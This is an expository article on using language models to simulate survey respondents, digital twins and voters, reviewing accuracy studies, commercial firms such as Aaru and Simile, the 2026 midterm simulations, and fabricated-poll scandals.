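The best commercial result comes from ranking products. Suchecki and Florès cite work by Maier and colleagues (2025), from the consultancy PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive, a former Simulmatics client. Across 57 surveys on personal-care products, language models simulating shoppers replied in free text, and a program converted each reply into a rating by comparing it with standard statements. The ratings ranked new product ideas by appeal with about 90 per cent of the reliability that people show when they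 answer twice. A manufacturer choosing between soaps mainly needs the right order, so an error that raises every rating equally matters much less than in a poll on a policy.

*Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, by Morris and Leff, is less favourable. They invited polling and market researchers to submit questions, then compared the answers of 2,000 Americans with those of a matching simulated sample. They found that the simulated sample failed on both political and non-political subjects. Verasight is again the publisher and has the same interest in the outcome, but taking questions from outsiders reduced its control over the test.

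Supporters of simulation can accept much of this and still find simulations useful. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) presents them as a complement to human data that could make research cheaper and help with people who do not respond to surveys. Suchecki and Florès recommend them for testing questionnaires and comparing broad segments of a population, but not for studying differences within a segment. Simulations can reveal a confusing question fairly inexpensively. Using them to decide how many people to interview is riskier, as the example of 33 interviews instead of 300 shows.

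Researchers have also tried to solve the problem in two ways, both of which require interviewing real people first. Some give models more than a list of traits, such as long interviews with named individuals, and others correct the models' results with fresh human answers.

### 395 personas and 480 voter types

The abortion study used sex, race, education and religion to divide Americans into 395 groups, close to the 480 voter types used in 1960. A persona is much more flexible than a voter type, since a model can use it to answer questions about a brand-new policy and give reasons in open-ended text.

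The Simulmatics table kept information that a persona can lose. If a voter type split 60–40 on foreign aid, the table recorded that split and carried it into the total. A persona that gives one answer may report only the majority view. Asking a model for percentages, as Jang and colleagues did, is closer to the 1960 method.

The table also recorded the number of interviews behind each figure, so users could see when a percentage was based on only a few people. The ANES file behind the 395 personas had 6,475 respondents, an average of about 16 per group, and some groups were far smaller. GPT-4's answer for a group looks equally confident whether its training text contained thousands of relevant opinions or none.

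Breaking survey results down by another trait doesn't change the totals, but adding a trait to the descriptions in the abortion study changed GPT-4's overall results. When the descriptions gave only sex, race and education, GPT-4's most common answer was that abortion should always be the woman's choice, the view of about half the real respondents. After the researchers added religion, its most common answer was that the law should allow abortion only after rape or incest or when the woman's life was in danger.

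The designers of the 1960 model also had to write down their assumptions about how voters would switch, so a reviewer could find the equation that favoured Nixon. A language model's answers must depend on some assumption about those voters too, but it isn't written as an equation that a reviewer could inspect.

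## Digital twins of individual people

The obvious remedy for the weaknesses of silicon samples is to give the model much more information about each person. A digital twin is based on hours of a person's own words or hundreds of their survey answers. Researchers can also test a twin more strictly than a persona, because they can ask the real person the same question and compare the answers.

### Two hours with an AI interviewer

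The founding study, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), recruited 1,052 American adults, with quotas for age, gender, race, region, education and party. A late 2026 revision, retitled *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, reran the analysis with a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5.

Each of them talked for about two hours with an AI interviewer. One program read the questions aloud, another transcribed the replies, and a language model decided whether to ask a follow-up or move on. The researchers borrowed most of their script from the American Voices Project, an academic interview study, so that they could not tailor it to their own tests. The script began with the person's life story and later covered subjects such as race and experiences of arrest. The average participant spoke about 6,500 words.

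Participants then completed four kinds of task:

- the core questions of the General Social Survey, 177 of which had fixed answer options;
- a 44-item questionnaire on the five personality traits that Cambridge Analytica had tried to predict;
- five economic games for real money, such as deciding how much of $5 to share with a stranger;
- five published experiments, including one on whether people want to blame a nursing-home worker more when the harm was deliberate.

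Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. They received $60 for the first round and $30 for the second.

The researchers made each twin simply by putting the whole interview transcript into the prompt and asking the model to predict how that person answered the survey. They dropped 27 questions that nearly duplicated something in the interview, which left 150 for scoring.

### How 69 per cent becomes 87

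The 2024 result that made the study famous was that twins reproduced people's survey answers with 85 per cent accuracy. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) stresses that this is a normalised figure and not the share of answers the twins got right. The formula is

normalised accuracy = share of answers the twin matches ÷ share of answers the person repeats two weeks later.

Normalised accuracy divides the share of a person's answers that the twin matches by the share that the person repeats when asked again. People change their answers, through second thoughts or carelessness, and a twin can't fairly be expected to match an answer that the person would not repeat. In the revised study, participants repeated 79.5 per cent of their answers and the interview twins matched 69.4 per cent, so normalised accuracy was 69.4 ÷ 79.5, or 87 per cent.

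The table applies the same division to the revised study's other results. The last column uses a different scale, on which giving everyone the sample's most common answer scores zero.

| Source of the answers | Match with the person | Normalised accuracy | Progress from the most common answer to the retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% | 44% | below zero |
| Most common answer for everybody | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
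| Twin with demographic facts only | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Twin with interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Twin with interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

A program that knew nothing about any individual would get a normalised accuracy of 75 per cent. With the interview, the twin reached 87 per cent, only half of the way from a uniform guess to the person's own consistency. A reader could mistake that figure for a sign of a near-perfect copy. Park and colleagues now give raw accuracy beside the retest figure in their main text, which is much clearer.

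The retest rate isn't a true ceiling either. Suppose someone answers "agree" to a question 80 per cent of the time and "disagree" 20 per cent of the time. She would match her own earlier answer 68 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A twin that always answered "agree" would match her 80 per cent of the time, for a normalised accuracy of 118 per cent. A twin can therefore score higher by answering more consistently than the person it copies.

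Two weeks is also too short to tell whether a twin made in 2024 still answers like the person it was based on in 2026. *Identity from the Outside* calls the study the strongest evidence so far but adds that it covers only recorded answers. The study did not test whether a twin could converse in a way that the person's friends would recognise.

### What the interviews improved

Twins given only demographic facts matched about one percentage point more answers than always guessing the most common answer would. Adding the interview raised the match by another nine points. Some of this gain came from retrieving answers already given in the interview. In a check on 200 participants, the transcripts contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For instance, a participant who mentions being enrolled in school probably has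 no supervisor at work. Twins given a random fifth of the transcript still matched 67.1 per cent of answers, so the full two-hour interview was not essential.

Richer material about each person also reduced the group-level errors in silicon samples. The spread of simulated answers was 70 per cent of the real spread with demographic facts only, and 87 per cent with interviews and survey answers. The average strength of the links between questions fell from 0.36 to 0.21, compared with 0.12 in the real answers. The extra information removed about half of the error on most such measures.

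Extra information about each person did not make the twins more accurate in the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best-informed twins' choices differed from people's actual choices by 0.29 on average. The error was 0.27 for twins with only demographic facts, and would have been 0.28 if everyone had been assigned the average choice. The twins' choices leaned towards whatever earned the most money. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how they act when money or reputation is at stake. Twins built from interviews may therefore be less useful to a council that wants to know who will ride the bus than to one that wants to know who approves of it.

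In the five experiments, the twins were good at distinguishing large effects from small ones, but they exaggerated the effects, typically by a factor of about five.

Three of the authors later founded Simile, the company that works with Gallup, and a fourth holds equity in it. The team collected the data before the company existed but revised the paper afterwards.

### The same people, new questions

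*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025) describes a public data set from a second research group. It covers 2,058 Americans who spent an average of 2.42 hours, over four sessions, answering 500 questions on their personality, reasoning, economic preferences and much else. In a first test on answers held back from the model, twins built from these data were 72 per cent accurate, or 88 per cent after normalisation. This appears to confirm Park's result.

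Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then gave twins of the same people a much harder test. The team, mostly at Columbia University and including Toubia, ran 19 new studies with 164 preregistered outcomes, on subjects from luxury goods and privacy to hiring by algorithm. In all, 1,784 of the original participants returned, and they and twins running on GPT-4.1 answered the same questions.

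Accuracy here measures how close a twin's answer is to the person's. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 scores 0.833. Each correlation compares people's answers with their twins' answers on a single outcome.

| What the model knew about the person | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
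| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Twins given more than 500 of a person's answers ("full twins") were not significantly more accurate than twins given 14 demographic facts, but their predictions correlated better with people's actual answers. Peng and colleagues use an example to explain how both can be true. Two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4. Demographic twins might predict 3 for both, while full twins might predict 3 and 5. Every prediction is one point off, but the full twins put the two people in the right order.

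Still, a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only 4 per cent of the variation among people. On questions from the European Social Survey, *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) obtained a median correlation of 0.21 from an ordinary regression on age, gender, education, income and left-right position, compared with 0.03 from language models. The surveys differ, so the results are not directly comparable, but one would hope for a higher correlation from 500 answers than from five.

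The twins' averages differed from the human averages by about a third of a standard deviation, roughly the error expected from a sample of ten people. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins were also too well informed, scoring perfectly where real participants made mistakes, and were more favorable toward technology, such as hiring by algorithm. Changing the model did not help much. The team tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, among others, and the highest correlation from any version was 0.23.

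### Taiwan and Pew

Most of this evidence is American, but Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, used a telephone survey taken after Taiwan's January 2024 election. For each respondent, they gave three freely available models five demographic facts and the answers to 28 questions, then asked for the answers to 14 others. The models saw no other individual's answers.

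The best model predicted people's answers correctly 52.1 per cent of the time. Always guessing the most common answer to each question would have scored 46.6 per cent, and the model could have done that without using any information about the person, because the prompt included the population's overall split on each question. Information about the person therefore added five or six points. A random forest, a standard statistical method, reached 58.3 per cent after training on about 960 other respondents. A simpler statistical model given only demographic facts scored 47.0 per cent, so nearly all the useful information was in people's other answers.

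Accuracy depended heavily on the topic. The three models averaged 67 per cent on which party would best improve welfare, a question where party loyalty almost determines the answer. They averaged 23 per cent on independence or unification with China, the central dispute in Taiwanese politics, compared with 56 per cent for the random forest. That question had eleven possible answers, which makes an exact match harder, but the random forest had to choose among the same eleven. Ku and colleagues consider the models inadequate to replace a survey.

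*Silicon Samples and Synthetic Surveys* (Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study published on 30 September, tested whether twins can reproduce the results of high-quality surveys. The study had more than one AI model use profile information to answer topical questions and questions about general opinion and factual knowledge. The twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. A chapter of the study, *AI survey samples poorly replicate human public opinion*, reports that they also exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look almost universal, which are faults of silicon samples that twins were supposed to fix.

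Pew Research Center openly has a stake in human polling. In a statement that May, it said AI might eventually imitate people's answers more accurately, but that the point of polling is to "ask real people about their views". That is a reason to keep polling however well twins perform, but it doesn't affect whether Pew measured the twins' errors correctly.

### Why the results differ

Park's twins did better than Columbia's, and this seems to have more to do with how close the information was to the questions than with the use of interviews. Park's twins built from survey answers matched 69.3 per cent of responses, practically the same as the interview twins. These survey twins predicted some General Social Survey answers from others in the same survey, while Columbia's had to predict opinions on privacy or luxury goods from personality tests and pricing exercises. But even in Taiwan, where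 every target question had a related question among the 28, the models gained only a few points.

Twins also do better on familiar material. Columbia's twins reproduced a well-known experiment in which people tend to accept whatever option is preselected, but not a new version of the same effect, probably because the first was described in the model's training data. Morris, Leff and Enns found a similar pattern in polling in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, also published by Verasight. Their twins came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump, but were off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Raising the number of twins from 500 to 5,000 cut the error only from 6.8 points to 6.7. Memorised totals cannot account for all of Park's result, however. The participants' individual answers were not public, and a model that had memorised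 only the national split would do about as well as one that always guessed the most common answer.

How accurate twins appear also depends on the measure. Normalised accuracy makes them look better than raw accuracy does, and raw accuracy makes them look better than correlation across people. Even two correlations may measure different things. For personality, Park's team correlated each person's five traits with the twin's five, and demographic twins scored 0.73. But most people rate themselves as more agreeable than neurotic, so a twin with the average profile would correlate well with nearly everyone without distinguishing any two people. Measured by the size of their errors, the demographic twins were no better than the average profile. The Columbia team correlated answers across people, one question at a time, which is the right measure for finding out who holds an opinion. *Psychometric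 Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) advises researchers to name the level they tested, since a twin can pass at one level and fail at another.

### The case for twins

Defenders can fairly say that the critics tested poor twins. Twins built with a strong recent model from an interview and survey answers agreed with their own person 73 per cent of the time and with a simulation that knew nothing about the person 64 per cent of the time. Twins given only demographics agreed with their own person 61 per cent of the time and with the uninformed simulation 75 per cent. On questions with ordered answers, the best-informed twins' answers had a correlation of 0.64 with participants' answers, compared with 0.76 between participants' own repeated answers. (This statistic estimates the correlation between underlying attitudes, so it tends to be higher than Columbia's.) The gap in accuracy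 between ideological groups shrank to 5.2 points, no larger than the gap in how consistently those groups repeated their own answers. The twins did about as well as a conventional statistical model trained on other people's answers to each target question, without needing those answers.

This case is strong for questions about general social attitudes, and it makes the Columbia result seem less conclusive, but it doesn't yet extend to new subjects. The Columbia data are public, so anyone can run newer models on them. A large improvement on those data would be more persuasive than another good score on the General Social Survey.

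The case for twins is weaker for estimating population averages. Park's best twins missed the average answer by 0.16 standard deviations. That is about as accurate as asking forty people, by the same calculation that equates Columbia's error with asking ten. The researchers paid 1,052 people $90 each, nearly $95,000 in all, to create the twins. Someone with a single question would do better to ask forty people, or preferably four hundred. Twins are worth the expense only when the subjects are close to what the interviews covered and somebody wants to ask hundreds of questions or learn how particular kinds of people differ.

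### Agreeing to be modelled

People who agree to a digital twin are agreeing to let it answer for them on subjects that nobody has thought of yet, whereas survey respondents see each question before deciding whether to answer it.

Park and colleagues spent more than six months working on the consent procedure with their university's ethics board. They told participants that the models would simulate how they might behave or answer, that other researchers might use the models, and that only academic use was allowed. They replaced names with pseudonyms but warned that "achieving complete anonymity remains challenging" and that the models might become better at inferring things over time. Participants can withdraw for up to 25 years after the study ends, and the researchers promised to tell them if the models' abilities change in major ways. Stanford holds the data, and Simile may not use it.

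Even these terms leave gaps. The AI interviewer was instructed not to press anyone who explicitly refused a question for privacy reasons. But a model that can work out from a transcript whether somebody has a supervisor can also guess at what they declined to discuss, and their refusal doesn't stop the twin from answering. The script also prompted people to talk about the arrests of relatives and friends, who had not consented, like the Facebook friends whose profiles Aleksandr Kogan's app collected. If a twin is only a transcript in a prompt, deleting the transcript is enough to withdraw someone from the study. Withdrawal is harder if researchers have also trained a model on many people's answers, as they did in the revised study, because removing one person's influence may require retraining it.

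Participants' data are even harder to withdraw once a dataset is public. Twin-2K-500 is valuable because anyone can check results against it, and Peng and colleagues count about 15,000 downloads. Its publishers withhold the identifiers that would let outsiders contact participants, but they cannot recall the downloaded copies. Park's group kept its interviews private, which protects the participants but prevents outsiders from fully checking the best-known result in the field.

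Companies may be able to build digital twins without recruiting anyone. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) study twins built from data that firms already hold, such as customer records, loyalty programmes and repeat surveys, and call this the most relevant case for marketing practice. A shopper who joined a loyalty scheme for the discounts agreed to have her purchases recorded, but she probably did not agree to a model that answers questions on her behalf. A firm could ask for that consent separately, tell her what the twin will be used for, and let her delete it. Some customers would refuse, and the simulated population would then have the same nonresponse problem as a poll.

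## Synthetic polls and focus groups in real elections

A forecast published before an election is an out-of-sample test of simulated voters, and officials later publish the results. The test is fairly easy because party loyalty predicts most people's votes. If simulated voters do worse than polls in an election, they are unlikely to do better on a local zoning rule.

### What Aaru promised and predicted

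Aaru, a New York company founded by two 19-year-olds and a 15-year-old, sells simulated voters. It uses census and other demographic data to create thousands of agents, as Chua (2024) describes in *An AI polling startup makes its predictions for the 2024 US election*. Each agent has hundreds of personality traits and receives the news such a person might follow. Aaru then asks the agents how they will vote.

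Aaru first drew attention for its forecast of a Democratic primary in New York. In June 2024, George Latimer won that primary against the sitting congressman, Jamaal Bowman, by 58.7 per cent to 41.3. Three months later, Semafor's *No people, no problem* (2024) reported that Aaru had predicted the result to within 371 votes without polling anyone.

Some of that precision must have been luck. About 80,000 people voted, so 371 votes is roughly half a percentage point. Aaru usually used about 5,000 agents, and even a perfect random sample of 5,000 real voters would come that close only about half the time. A company can also choose which forecasts to share with reporters.

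Aaru, like Greenfield's People Machine, became famous because of one election, but its founders drew much larger conclusions. Co-founder Cameron Fink told Semafor, "No traditional poll will exist by the time the next general election occurs." Aaru's polls took at most a minute and a half and cost less than a tenth as much as a survey of people.

Aaru's forecast for the 2024 presidential election predicted that Kamala Harris would narrowly win the Electoral College. It gave Donald Trump a 73.3 per cent chance in Arizona, 62.1 per cent in North Carolina and 61.8 per cent in Georgia, according to TASS's *AI predicts Harris' victory over Trump* (2024), which repeated figures from Semafor. Without those three states, Harris needed Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin. Trump won all six states and Nevada.

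Most of Aaru's predictions were wrong, according to Semafor's *AI polling company defends wrong predictions on the US election* (2024). Fink replied that "a coin flip is a coin flip" and that 53–47 is not significantly different from 48–52. He had a point, since one result cannot refute a forecast so close to even, but a Harris victory could not have confirmed it either. By Fink's standard, Aaru would need dozens of published forecasts before anybody could judge its agents, and the Latimer race would be only one.

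Aaru has since added more personal data. Roytburg (2026) reports in *A 21-year-old cofounder's sales pitch to clients* that, for a New York City mayoral primary, the company tried to simulate every voter using credit card purchases, food-delivery orders and demographic records. Its pitch has also become more modest. Co-founder Ned Koh tells clients, "Do not trust us. Do not trust our model." This is good advice, but to follow it a client needs some real answers to compare with the simulated ones.

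### Simile's investors and clients

Simile, Gallup's partner, makes broader claims. In *The Simulation Company*, it says it has built "the first AI simulation of society" and presents this as a way to preview the effects of products and policies. In July 2026 it raised $200 million at a $2 billion valuation (Dina, 2026, *Simile raises $200M to survey AI 'twins' of real consumers*). It aims to simulate all 8 billion people on Earth, according to PYMNTS's *Simile Raises $200 Million for AI Digital Twin Service*.

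The clients who praise Simile on its website include the drinks company Suntory, the Brazilian bank Itaú and the pharmacy chain CVS Health. An executive at CVS Health writes that with Simile "we can fail safely in a controlled environment". This praise is not independent evidence, because CVS Health's venture arm is one of Simile's investors, according to *AI公司Simile五个月估值达20亿美元* (2026), on the Chinese financial site CFi.CN. Testing ideas on simulated customers also carries a risk of its own, since a company may drop a good idea because they disliked it and never discover the mistake.

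Funding and client lists show that people expect the product to sell, but they are weak evidence of its accuracy. Simile works mainly in marketing and product research, where there is no official count to check its results against. It plans to use some of its funding for a "confidence model" that predicts how accurate each simulation will be. This could be very useful, because a few badly missed questions account for much of the error in simulations. But training the model would require many human answers, and its warnings would be hardest to trust on new subjects, where simulations are also least accurate.

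### Fourteen Senate races

Simulated voters had a good chance to beat the polls in the 2026 midterms, because the polls did badly. Democrats gained nine Senate seats for a 56–44 majority. Stevenson (2026) reports in *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections* that the final polling averages favoured the Republicans who lost the Texas governor's race and the South Carolina Senate race.

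Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, by Morris, Leff and Enns, is the most detailed public test. Verasight's business is surveying real people, so it has an interest in the outcome. After the election, it advertised that national polls using its data came within about 2 points of the House popular vote, while polling averages missed by more than 4.

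The team built the simulation in four steps:

1. They started with a poststratification table of 21 million cells, each for a different combination of traits.
2. They adjusted the table to match the 2024 election results and Pew Research Center's 2026 figures on party identification.
3. They drew 1,000 personas for each of 14 states with competitive Senate races.
4. They had GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, estimate each persona's probability of voting for each candidate.

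The forecasts were fixed five weeks before election day and later compared with polling averages from the same date. Error is measured on the margin between the two main candidates, so a forecast that puts the Democrat ahead by 2 points when she wins by 6 has an error of 4 points.

| Measure | Simulation | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error on the margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
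| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Error that remains without the average lean | 6.0 points | 5.1 points |
| Winners called, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

The third row follows from the first two, because squared RMSE is the square of the average lean plus the variance of the errors around it. For the simulation, √(8.3² − 5.7²) is 6.0. The simulation's stronger lean towards Republicans accounts for about two-thirds of the difference in squared error between the two methods. The simulation was not much worse than the polls at estimating the differences between states.

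A likely cause of the lean is that the team fitted the table to 2024, a good Republican year, and GPT-6 Sol did not move the personas far enough from it. The Simulmatics equation that started from Eisenhower's landslide had the same weakness. The largest errors support this explanation, since they were among young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024. Past votes are the least useful guide to these groups. Campaigns probably also have more to learn about them than about other voters.

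The simulation's estimates for demographic groups correlated at 0.79 with those of the CNN Voter Poll, but the differences between groups were too small. Morris and colleagues had also found groups pulled towards an even split in their June tests of digital twins, with errors of 13.8 points for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans but only 6.6 for the whole sample. Most studies of silicon samples find the opposite, with groups too far apart. Asking for probabilities may partly explain why the Senate test differed, because a persona can then be 60 per cent likely to vote Democratic instead of counting as a certain Democrat.

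The simulation did fairly well when its error is compared with that of a random sample. In an even race, a random sample of *n* voters has a standard error of 100/√*n* points on the margin, so one would expect an error of 8.3 points from about 145 voters and 6.4 points from about 244. Language models were worth far fewer respondents on the recent poll questions that Bang and colleagues used, so voting seems easier to simulate. A campaign with little money might accept the larger error if the simulation were cheap enough. But the simulation would still depend on human surveys, since Verasight's used Pew's figures on party identification.

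Polls close to election day can do much better. *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* (Stevenson, 2026) compared five pollsters' final surveys in six close Senate races. The New York Times and Siena missed the margin by 2.1 points on average, while Emerson missed by 7.15. These figures are not directly comparable with Verasight's, because they cover different races and average the errors without squaring them, but they do show how much the choice of human poll matters.

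Fourteen races cannot settle which method is better in general. If the two methods were equally accurate in the long run and all the errors were independent, a gap this large in either direction would still appear about one time in three. The errors were related, because the polls and the simulation both leaned Republican, so the 14 races contain less information than 14 separate elections would. However, the same surprises affected both methods, which makes the comparison between them fairer. The difference between calling ten winners and calling nine is almost no evidence that one method is better.

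The returns were also preliminary, and Verasight had built the simulation itself. Aaru or Simile could object that their own simulations would have done better, and could support this by publishing forecasts for many races before the next election.

### Ten points too Democratic

Another simulation of the same midterms leaned the other way. In *Polling Without People*, published in a journal of the American Political Science Association, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) tried to imitate how a person answers a survey question. They gave their personas biographies, memories of important events and, in some cases, recent news. The model then worked through the questions on turnout and candidate choice in stages.

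They ran this for one week of the House campaign and used a statistical model with poststratification to estimate the national and district results. The simulation had Democrats ahead by 18.7 points, compared with 8.7 in the polling average. Polls generally understated Democrats in 2026, so the simulation's error was probably smaller than 10 points. If the polling average stayed near 8.7 and was 4 to 5 points too low, the simulation was still 5 or 6 points too high.

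The extra detail moved the estimate towards Democrats compared with personas that had only demographic traits. Jonaitis and colleagues count this as the correct direction, judging by the polls. They also randomly assigned personas either to form a judgement from news or to answer without it. The personas with news favoured Democrats more, but the uncertainty was large. The researchers say their comparisons do not separate the effects of all the components or conclusively establish predictive accuracy.

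Verasight's simulated voters leaned Republican and these leaned Democratic, although both teams modelled the same country in the same year. The teams used different models, dates and elected offices, and they also made different decisions about what a persona should know. A client who sees only a single final percentage cannot tell how much those decisions affected it.

### The missing comparison with past votes

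Nobody appears to have shown that a simulation beat a forecast based on past votes alone in 2024 or 2026. Verasight mainly compared its simulation with polling averages, and Jonaitis and colleagues compared theirs with polls and simpler personas. Past votes matter as a baseline because Verasight's personas already reflected the 2024 results, so GPT-6 Sol would have added nothing if applying an ordinary midterm swing to those results worked as well.

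Political scientists have a suitable baseline for judging election simulations. In *ElectIt*, Ebanks, Katz and King forecast every House and Senate seat in 2026 from election results since 1946, incumbency, candidates' earlier races and the usual midterm penalty for the president's party. One version uses no district or state polls, and the data and methods are public. The three researchers plan to evaluate their forecasts once all results are final, and anyone with a simulation could then compare its accuracy with theirs on the same seats.

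A simulation would also have to compete with conventional poll-based forecasts. Morris (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*, lists forecasts that gave Democrats an 84 to 98 per cent chance of winning the House, with the highest figure coming from his own site. A campaign would therefore have learned very little from a simulated electorate that also predicted a Democratic House.

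### Simulated focus groups

Besides trying to predict who will win, campaigns hold focus groups, in which a moderator discusses an issue or an advertisement with perhaps ten voters. Some now hold them with simulated voters. Local firms have entered the market too. One in Oklahoma sells a market research tool with political uses that it calls the "Brains of Oklahomans" (Ramos, 2026, *An Oklahoma consulting firm is selling an AI tool*).

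Claudio Novelli, a researcher at Yale, and his colleagues set out conditions for this practice in *Fake Plastic Voters* (2026). He told Karpas (2026), in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, that a party should first ask what the group is for. If it wants to understand how people feel about an issue or how they make sense of politics, it should not use a simulation, because silences, embarrassment and body language are part of what a focus group reveals.

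A simulation may be acceptable when the party is choosing between actions, such as two messages or two positions, depending on the risk and on how closely the simulated voters resemble real ones. Using a simulation to brainstorm inside the party carries almost no risk, but a decision to join an alliance is far too important to base on one.

Novelli ranks personas made by simply asking ChatGPT to invent them as the least like real people. They tend to behave like an average person and leave out the unusual voters who can change other people's minds. Digital twins of real individuals are the most lifelike but raise the most legal and computing difficulties. He prefers a simulated population that matches the public's overall mix of traits without copying any individual.

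The attention to risk is sensible, because a party that tries three slogans on simulated renters and then tests the best two on real renters loses very little if the simulation is wrong. Ranking messages is also closer to what simulations do well, as the soap study suggests. But simulations can exaggerate how much a message matters, and the experiments on tailored messages give little reason to expect large gains from writing a different one for each group.

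Understanding voters and choosing an action are harder to separate than the conditions imply. A party that uses a simulation to test a position on rent control is relying on it to reflect how renters feel about the issue. Personas that match the public's mix of traits can still misstate its opinions. Verasight's personas matched the 2024 vote and current party identification, yet they did poorly on young voters and independents.

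Allen Porter describes the temptation to ask a model instead of voters in *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters* (2026), an article in the trade magazine Campaigns & Elections. In his example, a campaign manager asks a model on the morning after a debate what undecided voters now think, and quickly gets a convincing answer that no voter has given. Porter considers politics a harder case for this method than household products because opinion can change so quickly.

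Aaru's agents were supposed to deal with this by following the news. After a gunman shot Trump in July 2024, many of them immediately switched to Trump, then switched back within hours as more news about the shooter came out. Real voters may have reacted that way, or the model may have produced a plausible story about how voters react. A campaign would have needed interviews with real voters from the same hours to tell which.

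Jennifer Stromer-Galley of Syracuse University, who also spoke to Karpas, worries about politicians relying on such answers. Politicians help set the subjects the public thinks about. If they learn what "people think" from a model and repeat it in speeches, the public hears an artificial opinion presented as its own. She also points out that human focus groups never captured public opinion perfectly.

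### Fabricated polls

In August 2026 an unknown firm called Median Strategies published polls that it later admitted were fake. They covered the Democratic primary for governor of Wisconsin, the Nevada governor's race and the Los Angeles mayoral race. The Axios journalist Neal Rothschild (2026) reports in *Synthetic everything is warping America* that Median's Wisconsin poll had Francesca Hong leading David Crowley by 23 points, but Crowley won by half a point.

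Median's results were fabricated, not produced by a simulation, which follows a procedure that others can repeat and check. Axios includes the affair in a story about an "AI-enabled" flood of false content, but neither Axios nor the Associated Press reports that a language model produced the numbers. The Wisconsin miss is therefore not evidence about the accuracy of simulated voters.

The effect on the public is similar, because in both cases people read about opinions that nobody gave. Karen Bass, the mayor of Los Angeles, cited a 12-point lead in Median's poll as a sign that her campaign was "gaining momentum", and deleted the post after the poll was exposed as fake. Median called the operation a "short-term social experiment" on how unverified polls spread. Rahil Prakash, a 21-year-old recent graduate, later told The Guardian that he was behind it.

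Some safeguards worked. The New York Times, RealClearPolitics and FiftyPlusOne left Median's polls out of their databases, according to *Fake polling from mysterious company highlights danger of unvetted election surveys* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. Median had not said who ran it and did not answer questions. Mary Radcliffe of FiftyPlusOne warned that a forger who gave plausible answers might have got past these safeguards.

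In October, Radcliffe, Morris and Burton (2026) described in *FiftyPlusOne just caught a pollster faking data* how Wedgewood Polls had passed their checks by naming two people, one with real polling experience, and supplying a methodology statement. The firm also collected donations to pay for polls and shared what it presented as raw survey data. When FiftyPlusOne sent it questions about the investigation, Wedgewood publicly admitted that it had made up the data.

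By then the figures had entered well-known polling averages, according to *How Wedgewood's sham polls fooled the media* by the pollster Roth Smith (2026). The article also links Wedgewood's polling to a candidate's withdrawal from a Democratic primary in Michigan. If that is right, fake polls left voters with one fewer candidate to choose from. Smith mentions suspicions that both firms wanted to move prediction markets, where people bet on elections, but their motives remain unclear.

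Language models could make this kind of fraud easier, whether or not either firm used one. A forger who must supply raw data needs thousands of answers that fit together, and a silicon sample can provide them in minutes. Disclosure rules help with honest companies that use simulations, but a forger would ignore them. Investigators could look for the known faults of silicon samples, such as too little disagreement within parties, though a careful forger could correct for those. An auditor could find out whether the interviews took place by telephoning some of the respondents, if the pollster's privacy promises allowed it.

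## Testing policies on simulated citizens

An election simulation has to reproduce a choice that people already understand. To test a policy, researchers have to predict how people would respond to something that has not happened yet, as Simulmatics did in 1960 when it simulated an open quarrel over Kennedy's religion.

Stockholm's congestion charge shows why testing a policy on simulated citizens is harder than reproducing a poll. For the first seven months of 2006, the city ran a trial in which drivers paid to cross into or out of the centre. Polls before the trial found that most residents opposed the charge. Traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth, and in a referendum that September the city's voters narrowly chose to keep the charge. A simulation in 2005 that matched the polls exactly would have been wrong about the referendum. When polled, residents had not yet experienced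 the lighter traffic and could hardly have said how they would feel about it.

A policy tester needs to know the treatment effect, which is the average response with a policy or message minus the average response without it. Suppose a council wants to know whether support for a charge would rise if a leaflet promised to spend the revenue on buses.

| | Support without leaflet | Support with leaflet | Effect |
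|---|---|---|---|
| Real residents | 35% | 41% | +6 |
| Simulation A | 50% | 56% | +6 |
| Simulation B | 37% | 37% | 0 |

Simulation B is never off by more than 4 points and would look accurate in any comparison with a poll, but it shows no effect from the leaflet. Simulation A is 15 points too high both times, but it gets the effect exactly right because the errors cancel in the subtraction. Some faults of silicon samples might therefore matter less in experiments than in polls.

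### Seventy survey experiments

The best evidence that they do matter less comes from *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024), which collected 70 experiments on representative samples of Americans. Participants read different messages or scenarios and then answered questions. GPT-4 played participants with various demographic profiles, and the researchers compared its average answers between conditions. Across 476 effects, predicted and actual results correlated at 0.85, at least as high as human forecasters achieved.

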